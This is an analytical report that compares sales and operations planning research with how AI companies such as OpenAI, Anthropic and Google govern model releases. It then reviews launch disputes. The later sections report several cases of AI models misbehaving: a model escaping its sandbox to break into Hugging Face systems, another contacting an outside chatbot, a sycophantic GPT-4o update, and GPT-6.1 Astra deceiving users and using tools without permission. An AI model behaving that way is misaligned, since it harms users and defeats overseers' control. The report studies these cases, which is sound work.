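*The Impact of Sales and Operations Planning on Supply Chain Performance*, a doctoral thesis from Lancaster University (Goh, 2019), came closer to measuring results. Goh invited about 3,600 experienced planners to take part and, after screening the replies, analyzed answers from 568 in 87 countries. They rated how much the process had improved their company's order fulfillment, stock levels, delivery times and flexibility.

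Goh then tested six integrating mechanisms from Tuomikangas and Kaipia's review. These are arrangements that bring departments with different goals to a joint decision. Strategic alignment means that the plan serves the company's strategy and that sales plans can change when operations has a problem. Information means collecting and using data. Organization refers to the planning team and its roles. Culture refers to trust, communication and support from senior managers. Performance management means tracking results against targets. Procedure means formal steps and a fixed schedule.

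| Mechanism | Simple correlation with performance | Standardized coefficient, allowing for the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic alignment | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Information | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Organization | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Culture | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Performance management | 0.54 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Procedure | 0.27 | −0.19 |

Companies with formal procedures reported better results on average, probably because they also tended to have better information and clearer roles. But among companies that were alike in those respects, the ones with more formal procedures reported worse results. This drawback was more than twice as large in companies with at least 50,000 employees as in smaller ones. Extra steps may slow people down. However, the answers about procedure and organization overlapped a good deal, with a correlation of 0.66, so their effects are hard to separate.

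The negative result may also be compatible with Ambrose and Rutherford's finding that clear procedures helped, because they measured how team members felt about the process. They asked whether the team used a standard format, knew its information sources and had a precise timetable. Members may like having these procedures even if the procedures don't improve deliveries.

The high figure for strategic alignment also needs some caution, because the same person rated both alignment and performance. Goh considers it implausible that good performance could improve alignment, but a planner whose company has cut its stock and delivery times may well conclude that its plans must have been aligned. Many respondents also ran the process they were rating. Goh's statistical checks found no serious bias from this, and the respondents were far from unanimous in praising the process, but stock and delivery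 records would be better evidence than their estimates.

### Why many companies are disappointed

Thirty-four percent of Goh's respondents said the process had little or no effect on their company's performance. Ambrose and Rutherford start from the view that it has not delivered the benefits companies expected, a view they say experts share. They also cite a 2014 survey of 88 managers at European manufacturers, most of whom placed their company's process at a low, reactive stage of development.

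Goh's respondents with disappointing results often mentioned a lack of support from management or of acceptance in the rest of the company. Comments also suggested that companies tracked their performance but did not always act constructively on what they found, which may explain why performance management had no clear link with results. Culture had only a small coefficient, even though respondents often brought it up. Goh suggests it may work indirectly, by making the other mechanisms possible.

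Ahmed (2026), in *Perspectives on sales and operations planning*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports that companies still struggle to integrate their departments, even though researchers have established the benefits of the process and how to set it up. Ahmed argues that setting up a process does not guarantee integration, because integration takes resources, and new technology cannot make up for problems in a company's structure, culture and relationships.

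Based on three studies of company cases, Ahmed also concludes that no single design suits every company. The amount of integration a company needs varies with the step of the cycle and the planning situation. Ahmed found that during supply chain disruptions, such as the pandemic and the computer chip shortage that followed, companies use temporary planning processes alongside the routine one. A monthly meeting is too slow when a supplier has just closed, and an AI company that discovers a dangerous flaw the day after a committee meeting would similarly need to act before the next one.

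The research as a whole makes it likely that the process helps companies that use it seriously, but there is much less evidence about why. A stronger test would follow companies before and after they adopted the process, compare them with similar companies that did not, and use their actual records of stock and deliveries. The case studies in Goh's thesis found measurable improvements after companies introduced the process, but they covered only two companies.

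Neither Ambrose and Rutherford nor Goh measured how often an objection changed the plan, or how often people dropped an objection that nobody had answered. Their results can show that some features are associated with smoother planning or better deliveries, but a team that suppressed its conflicts instead of settling them might have given many of the same answers.

### Features to look for in any forum

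The evidence favors the features below, some much more strongly than others. Someone who can read a forum's papers and talk to its members could check whether it has each one.

- Everyone works from the same evidence, and each side writes down the assumptions behind its figures. This has the most consistent support, since the Leitax case and the surveys by Goh and by Ambrose and Rutherford all point the same way.
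- An objection can change the plan. In Goh's survey, strategic alignment had the strongest link with performance, and it includes changing sales plans when operations runs into trouble. A forum that has never altered a date or a product because of what a member said probably lacks this feature.
- The people who make an estimate finish it before anyone bargains over the decision, and the estimate stays on record even if the company decides against what it suggests. The rule that demand forecasts must be unconstrained serves this purpose. The surveys did not test it separately.
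- Each side has to defend its figures to people who know enough to challenge them and have a reason to do so. The support comes mainly from Leitax, where the departments had kept their separate incentives.
- Managers settle most disputes themselves and send the rest to executives as worked-out alternatives. Ambrose and Rutherford found slightly less collaboration in teams that needed approval from above for even small matters.
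- Members know when the forum meets and what they have to bring, and they can call an extra meeting if something urgent comes up. Beyond that, more procedure may do harm, especially in a large company.
- The departments do what they agreed to do, and someone later compares the results with the plan and acts on the difference. Tracking results without acting on them seems to achieve little.
- The person who runs the process belongs to neither side. The evidence for this is thin. Ambrose and Rutherford report that sales departments often resist the process when its owner comes from operations, but they leave open whether the owner's department affects the results.

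## Which decision forums do AI companies have, and who has the final say?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the go/no-go decision or names someone else to make it. An internal committee advises, and the board can reverse the decision. Other leading AI companies divide the work in a broadly similar way. Specialists assess the evidence, and senior executives decide. The companies differ mainly in how easily executives can go ahead without the specialists' agreement.

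METR found that the companies' safety frameworks commonly promise both internal and external oversight of whether the company follows its own policy, though each company's approach differs.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI used to share a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. According to OpenAI's 2023 description, the board had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4. Some of its members did not work for OpenAI.

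OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot refuse a release. Appendix B of the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out the group's role. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate.

The members are leaders from different parts of OpenAI, but the framework does not list which parts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the head of product has a seat or safety staff are in the majority. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group can send a recommendation without a vote or consensus. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but Appendix B does not require the chair to pass on a minority view. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership can also drop a persistent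 objector by not renewing the appointment.

The group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. It also approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm and so determine what testers look for. It can ask for more tests or seek an independent expert's opinion. These powers affect how much the executives know when they make their decision.

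Leadership then decides whether to accept the residual risk and release the model. Under Appendix B, it can also decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" a launch by withholding its advice. This rule addresses a reasonable concern, since without it a chair who disliked a launch could stop it by never calling a meeting, and nobody would have to justify the delay.

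But the rule is broader than it needs to be to prevent filibusters. It sets no waiting period, so leadership could go ahead before the group has looked at the evidence. OpenAI could have prevented them by letting leadership proceed only after the group missed a deadline. The need to act quickly in emergencies doesn't fully explain the rule either, because Appendix B has a separate fast track for urgent reports.

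Suppose a tester finds that a new model's safeguards against biological misuse fail too often. The finding goes into the Safeguards Report, and the advisory group recommends releasing the model only to vetted laboratories. The chief executive can accept that limit, choose a different one, or release the model to everyone and accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for the documents, and the board can reverse the decision if it knows about it. Appendix B promises the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't list which decisions leadership must report.

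The committee's powers have grown since then. Appendix B lets it review decisions and demand information, but leaves reversing decisions to the full board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can now require safety measures itself, including halting a release. Its chair sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

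The tester also has a more direct route through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or about how the company carries it out. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises in the framework to investigate possible noncompliance, but it doesn't promise to review a case where a tester thinks the group followed every rule and still misjudged the risk.

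In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three oversight bodies, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during an investigation in which two of them took part, and they asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whichever account is right, employees will hesitate to appeal to these bodies if they are unsure which conversations the company allows.

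The advisory group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whether the team remains matters because Appendix B calls for the group to review the relevant reports but does not guarantee that an independent team will write them.

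### Two frameworks for the same models

When OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document refers readers to Appendix B for how the company governs releases, so it does not set up a second release committee. But the two frameworks cover different risks and give roles to different people.

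| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | OpenAI's own rules for severe risks | Legal requirements in California and the European Union |
| Risks with set levels | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
| Risks without set levels | Several "research categories", including models that undermine safeguards | Harmful manipulation |
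| Scale | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Models covered | Any launch that could plausibly reach a new threshold, including some for internal use only | Models that meet the legal definitions, mostly after external release |
| Board oversight | Safety and Security Committee | The same committee for major changes to the framework, and the board of OpenAI Ireland for European purposes |
| Who handles changes | The advisory group recommends and leadership decides | The legal department runs the process, and both boards see major changes |

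The scales largely match for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI describes Tier 3 in almost the same words as the Critical level, and Tier 2 closely follows the High level. A model that reaches Critical for cybersecurity, as Astra did, would presumably also be in Tier 3.

The important difference is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. With a Tier 3 model, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory.

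The *Preparedness Framework* covers part of the same danger under self-improvement, but deceiving its monitors does not by itself push a model over a threshold. If the model has reached High or Critical in another area, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would hold up against the deception. A tester worried about a deceptive model with no other dangerous abilities would therefore have a stronger case under the newer framework.

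It is unclear how much OpenAI uses the newer scale. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. According to the complaint, OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any major release since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and had instead published assessments under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with the California law.

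OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. If it did not, its leaders accepted Astra's residual risk without the loss-of-control assessment that their own framework describes. The published documents do not show which happened.

OpenAI Ireland is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its directors oversee the models' risks there. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not explain what happens if the directors object to a release that the chief executive has approved, or whether they could stop it in Europe alone.

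OpenAI also applied the *Preparedness Framework* to a case for which it had expected to write new rules. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. The update was still in progress on August 18, 2026, two weeks before the company announced that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. The executives who make release decisions also have the final say on changes to the framework, subject to the board. The framework constrains them less if they can rewrite it during a dispute.

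### Decisions before release

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its rules for training and internal use. Some of these rules settle disagreements very differently from Appendix B.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which they can do without an executive's approval. A launch, by contrast, can go ahead even if the advisory group has serious doubts about it.

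The difference makes some sense, because pausing one training run for a few hours costs much less than delaying a launch, and a model that is breaking out of its test environment may do damage within minutes. But the comparison shows that OpenAI is willing to make caution the default in some disputes. It could do the same for releases, for example by requiring the chief executive to give written reasons before overruling the group.

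A default is useful only if people act on it. In the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, the model sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the teams far exceeded the limit.

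OpenAI has since described a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher has not built a stop function into the experiment. The teams still have to agree to give the order.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also involves the oversight bodies in the safety reviews between stages. The advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them, 日本時事新聞 reports. The word "may" means that a review might never reach the group. This matters most for internal use, when a model can access the company's Slack messages and source code but outsiders may not know it exists.

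The group does have the final say on one kind of dispute. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish a safety incident, even one that caused no harm, and if colleagues disagree about whether to publish it, the group decides.

Safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe, could also change how these reviews work. OpenAI is working on a framework for them, and its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved. Objectors could challenge specific claims in a safety case, such as a claim that monitors would catch an escape. But someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and an advisory group whose members depend on leadership for reappointment may judge it differently from an outside expert.

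The four outside groups in the November 2026 pilot provide some of that independence. OpenAI's protocol for their work covers dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication of findings.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other companies

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient and whether to release it. The officer was an employee responsible for making sure the company designed and carried out the policy well. Staff sent both of them reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The policy text included no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

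An officer who shares the decision has a stronger position than an adviser, because the chief executive cannot treat the officer's objection as one opinion among many. But this arrangement relies heavily on one person. If the officer also helps run the company's research or owns a lot of its stock, the safety function may be less independent than the officer's title suggests. A committee can at least include several people with different careers and loyalties.

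Anthropic's policy also required the two officers to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before any release that depended on these reports. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust has no direct vote on a launch, but it can choose a majority of the board that oversees launches. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the policy called for a way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

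Anthropic replaced this version with version 3 in February 2026. The new policy puts more weight on regular public risk reports and a published plan for improving safety. The reports may help outsiders challenge the company's reasoning, but they do not by themselves give employees more power inside it.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. The company's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named both councils, along with a Google council for trust and compliance, as bodies that could approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. Once a model had reached that level, the company could make it generally available only after the appropriate body had found the safety case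 adequate.

A council that must approve the safety case formally has more power than one that only advises. But senior managers lead the councils, and the phrase "appropriate body" lets Google decide which council handles a dispute. A product team that expected a strict review from one council would have a reason to get its case sent to another.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the decision to executive officers or their delegates, after a review of the model's risks and benefits. Employees can report concerns anonymously through the company's usual channels. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, describes a review by experts from several disciplines, followed by a decision by senior leaders. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI planned to name "risk owners", each responsible for particular risks, but the framework does not describe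 a release committee.

The table compares the six companies. It uses OpenAI's documents up to November 2026 and the other companies' 2025 frameworks. Later versions of those frameworks may differ.

| Company | Who appoints the members | Decides or advises | Who can overrule the outcome | Where an objector can appeal | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Advises on releases | Chief executive or delegate, then the board and its committee | Raising Concerns Policy | System cards with tests, safeguards and reasons for release, sometimes redacted |
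| Anthropic | No committee; two officers decide | Decides | Board | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the complaint concerns that officer | System cards and summaries of risk assessments |
| Google DeepMind | Company leadership | Councils approve safety cases | Google's senior leadership | Ordinary company channels | Model cards and some framework reports |
| Microsoft | No separate committee; executive officers decide | Decides | Chief executive and board | Ordinary company channels, with anonymity | Information on capabilities and risk levels |
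| Meta | Company leadership | Reviewers advise and senior leaders decide | Chief executive | Ordinary company channels | Its framework and information on some models |
| xAI | No committee described | Risk owners manage particular risks | Company leadership | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety | Model cards |

All six companies choose their own reviewers, as businesses normally do. But an operations manager in a factory planning meeting controls something that sales needs. A safety reviewer whom the chief executive appointed and can ignore has little to bargain with except the strength of the evidence and the possibility that the board or the public will hear about it.

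The companies describe their evidence in more detail than the discussions about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both specify reports that decision-makers must receive. Their published rules don't require an equivalent report from the commercial side, so the advisory group may have to propose a limited release without knowing what the product team knows about customers and costs. A short written statement from the product team would fill that gap and give both sides figures to defend.

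OpenAI's rules are weakest on timing. They require a review before deployment but set no minimum number of days between the review and the launch. They also do not stop the commercial team from announcing a launch date before the group has met. The group could comply fully with Appendix B even if it received the Safeguards Report two days before launch. Sales and operations planning avoids part of this problem by using a fixed calendar.

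AI companies do not release models on a monthly schedule, so a company would need to set review deadlines by counting backward from each launch. It could require final test results 15 working days before release and let the product team announce a date only after the group had made its recommendation. If testers then found a serious flaw on day 14, the company would have time to fix it without breaking a promise to customers.

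Appeals are also limited. Most companies give staff a way to report rule violations, but few disputes about a release are that simple. A product lead and a tester may agree on the test results and on what the framework requires, and still disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff have to take that kind of disagreement up to the same managers who will decide it.

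### What the outside ratings measure

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, provides the most detailed ratings of these structures. It scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

OpenAI scored 75 percent for its go/no-go protocol but 0 percent for having a management risk committee, even though it has a Safety Advisory Group. The first criterion is whether a company has defined how it makes release decisions, and Appendix B does that quite clearly by naming the adviser, the decision-maker and the overseer. The second is whether it has a dedicated committee of managers that meets regularly to deal with risk.

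The advisory group plausibly falls short of the second criterion because it gives advice and mostly reviews one deployment at a time. The framework sets no regular schedule for its meetings. A management risk committee would track all the company's risks whether or not a launch was coming up. It might notice that three releases relied on the same monitoring system, so that one failure would expose all three. The advisory group can advise leadership on longer-term changes, but Appendix B does not require it to keep a running account of risks across the company.

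The scores help identify gaps in what companies have promised. A company can use a low score to find a rule it could add, and an employee can later cite a published rule in an argument. But the study scored documents, so a company that runs a good committee without describing it in its framework would get no credit for it. A company could also raise its score by describing a committee that rarely meets.

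The protocol's score of 75 percent does not measure how well OpenAI handles disputes. A clear rule can still be weak. For example, the rule that lets leadership decide without the advisory group is clear, but it makes the group easier to ignore. To judge how the protocol works in practice, a rater would need to know how often the group recommended against a release, how often leadership overruled it, and what reasons leadership gave.

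The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades each company on governance and on subjects such as current harms, safety research and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

The institute also uses companies' answers to a questionnaire, which are self-reported but can reveal practices that a framework leaves out. An overall grade is even less informative about a release forum than the scores for single criteria, because strong safety research can make up for a weak committee. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade even though, under their policies at the time, a safety officer at Anthropic shared in the release decision while OpenAI's safety group could only advise.

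## What has happened when a launch date met a safety objection?

Outsiders know of only a few launch disputes in enough detail to tell who objected, on what evidence, and what the company did next. Most were at OpenAI, partly because former employees, journalists and a lawsuit have revealed more about it than about its rivals. Until spring 2025, the launch went ahead in every well-documented case. Since then, companies have announced two delays or restrictions and one cancellation.

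### GPT-4 in Bing, 2022

In 2022 Microsoft was preparing a version of its Bing search engine that would answer questions with the help of an OpenAI model. It tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India. The Deployment Safety Board, the committee Microsoft shared with OpenAI, had not yet reviewed the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that a small test had included results from an early GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later.

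Nobody consulted the board before Microsoft chose the launch date, so it could not object in time. According to Kokotajlo, its members learned from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft opened the new Bing to the public in February 2023. Within days, some users were receiving insults and declarations of love, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. An earlier review might also have missed this behavior, but the reviewers would have had the complaints from India to work from.

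Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, brought up the Indian test when she testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. She was more worried about the precedent than about the harm this model could do. Her point is strong, because a review only protects anyone if it also happens when people expect no problems. If a partner can skip it for a small trial of a search engine, the next team with a tight deadline will argue that its trial is small too.

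Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness and asked her questions that served their case. She also said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products, according to a court report in Piedmont Exedra. She left after the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI.

The same lawyers claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. An expert on nonprofit governance testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the lawyers' account was true, and it was not his role to verify it.

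### Google's Bard, 2023

The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 alarmed Google's leaders. On February 6, 2023, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and promised to open it to the public within weeks. Google's reviewers were still assessing Bard in March, so delaying the launch over a negative finding would have meant breaking that promise.

Employees who tried Bard gave specific reasons to delay its launch. Davey Alba and Julia Love reported for Bloomberg in April 2023 that Bard's advice on landing a plane would have led to a crash, and that one tester thought its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February, an employee had posted an internal message asking colleagues not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people saw it.

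Two of the reviewers concluded that Bard was not ready. Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the *New York Times* that Jen Gennai, who led the review group, changed the reviewers' document, removing the recommendation against launching and playing down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She also said that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed.

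Gennai told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, and that they had made the decision. Google launched Bard on March 21 in the United States and Britain, with a waiting list, extra safeguards and a warning that it could be wrong.

Gennai's view of the reviewers' job has some merit because it separates risk analysis from risk evaluation. But this separation only works if the decision-makers see the estimate as the reviewers wrote it. It is not publicly known whether the senior leaders saw the original document or only the edited one. If they saw the original, they overruled an objection they had read and partly addressed it by limiting the launch. If they saw only the edited version, they may not have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

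Google had also become less strict before the review took place. Alba and Love reported that in December 2022 Gennai told colleagues that releasing products faster might require some compromises. Google scored its products on several topics. A product still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness. A lower pass mark can be reasonable for an experimental product, but reviewers have little chance of winning if managers lower it after a rival's launch and before anyone has measured the product.

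### The first test of OpenAI's framework, 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Deepa Seetharaman reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that executives wanted to get ahead of Google. OpenAI had published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* five months earlier, and GPT-4o was the first major model it had to test under the new rules.

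Seetharaman reported that OpenAI's testers had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and could not double-check their results. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in the *Washington Post* that the company squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that it had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One employee complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

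OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the *Post* that the tests had met the company's requirements but had not been done in the best way, and that the team was rethinking its approach.

The objection here was about the amount of testing. No tester is known to have found a danger before launch that executives then ignored. The preliminary results were good enough for release, but the testers had no time to check how reliable they were. Safety staff have difficulty winning this kind of dispute because a tester who asks for more time cannot point to anything wrong with the model.

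Seetharaman also reported that a later analysis found GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change what people believe and get them to act on it. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated the model's persuasive writing slightly above the line between low and medium risk. At the time, the framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium or lower. If this was the result Seetharaman had heard about, a slower review would have changed the rating but not the decision to release the model.

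The short schedule may have done no harm in this case, but that was partly luck, because nobody knew in May whether the model would cross a more important safety threshold. Staff also saw that leaders would treat the date as fixed even when the company was using its new safety rules for the first time.

### The update that flattered users, 2025

The best documented dispute is about a much smaller release, an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and reinforced doubts and negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 to reduce the flattery and started restoring the previous version the next day.

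OpenAI published a long review on May 2 explaining how this had happened. The company trains such updates with reward signals, which are scores based on how good the model's answers are. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

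The update then went through the usual checks. Automated tests of its abilities looked good. Users seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. Expert testers also talked to the model before launch, a step OpenAI staff call a "vibe check". Some of them thought its behavior felt slightly off.

OpenAI's staff had to choose between favorable A/B results and the testers' impressions. They launched because users had responded well, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. None of its standard prelaunch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against those results. Some OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

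More A/B test data would not have helped, because flattery improved the test results. Suppose, with invented figures, that flattery is dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, for example when the user is delusional, and mildly pleasant in the rest. A trial of 50,000 conversations would include about five dangerous ones. Even if all five users pressed thumbs-down, the average rating would hardly change, and a delusional user who has just been told he is right may well press thumbs-up.

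OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and had worried more about tone and style. But Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users, and that staff had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the objection was more precise than OpenAI's review suggests, and OpenAI still gave more weight to the user data. The reporters also found that users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day.

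Neither account names a committee that heard the testers' doubts or the person who made the final decision. OpenAI had not announced a launch date and would have lost very little by keeping the old version for another month. There was no deadline, and the commercial pressure came from a good trial result.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its launch process:

- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch, considering both the measurements and the testers' impressions.
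- Problems such as deception, unreliability, invented facts and a bad personality can block a launch, even if nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B results look good.
- Some users can volunteer to try an update and comment on it before the general release.
- Staff will test for sycophancy before launch and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- The company will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

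The second change directly addresses the mistake of April 2025. OpenAI promised that a tester with a well-founded suspicion would no longer need numbers to stop a launch. However, a suspicion can block a launch only if the person approving the model's behavior believes it, and OpenAI did not say who that would be.

### A model that OpenAI could not take back, 2025

OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own computers, in early summer. In June it moved the release to later in the summer. On July 11 Altman postponed it again, without setting a new date, because the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back," Samaa TV reported.

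The delay was commercially awkward for OpenAI. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had presented its own large open model, Kimi K2, hours earlier. Developers tired of waiting for OpenAI could use that instead.

OpenAI released the model on August 5, 25 days after announcing the delay. Before the release, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a determined misuser could do. The copy did not reach the High level in either area. According to the model's documentation, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing and agreed with the conclusion, so this is one of the few cases where the public knows which group reviewed the evidence. OpenAI also gave its reason for the delay and the question it needed to answer, and later published the answer.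 It is less clear whether anyone at the company had argued against waiting.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

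The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic's caution therefore had a solid basis.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given the company about two months to prepare a safer version and defenders the same time to repair their systems.

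It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's product and safety teams disagreed, or who proposed the restriction. Anthropic did not break a public promise about its launch date. But the restricted release was a compromise between launching and waiting. It let the company earn money from some customers, and gain a reputation for both power and caution, while keeping the model away from most potential attackers.

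Other companies chose the same compromise. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared OpenAI's September 3 release of GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI first gave Astra to organizations in its Daybreak Access program and planned to let paying ChatGPT customers use it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that Google gives only vetted defenders a version of Gemini with looser restrictions on hacking.

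Limiting access works well when the danger is misuse by customers, because the company can choose who they are, but it helps much less when the model itself misbehaves. A trustworthy customer can still lose files to a model that ignores instructions, the kind of problem OpenAI found in its next model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but dropped the plan on September 28. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and finishing difficult tasks without human help.

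Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra on deception and what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services without permission, even when that might be unsafe.

The two faults make each other worse. If a coding assistant exceeds its instructions but reports this accurately, the user can undo the damage. If it also hides what it did, the user may not find out until much later.

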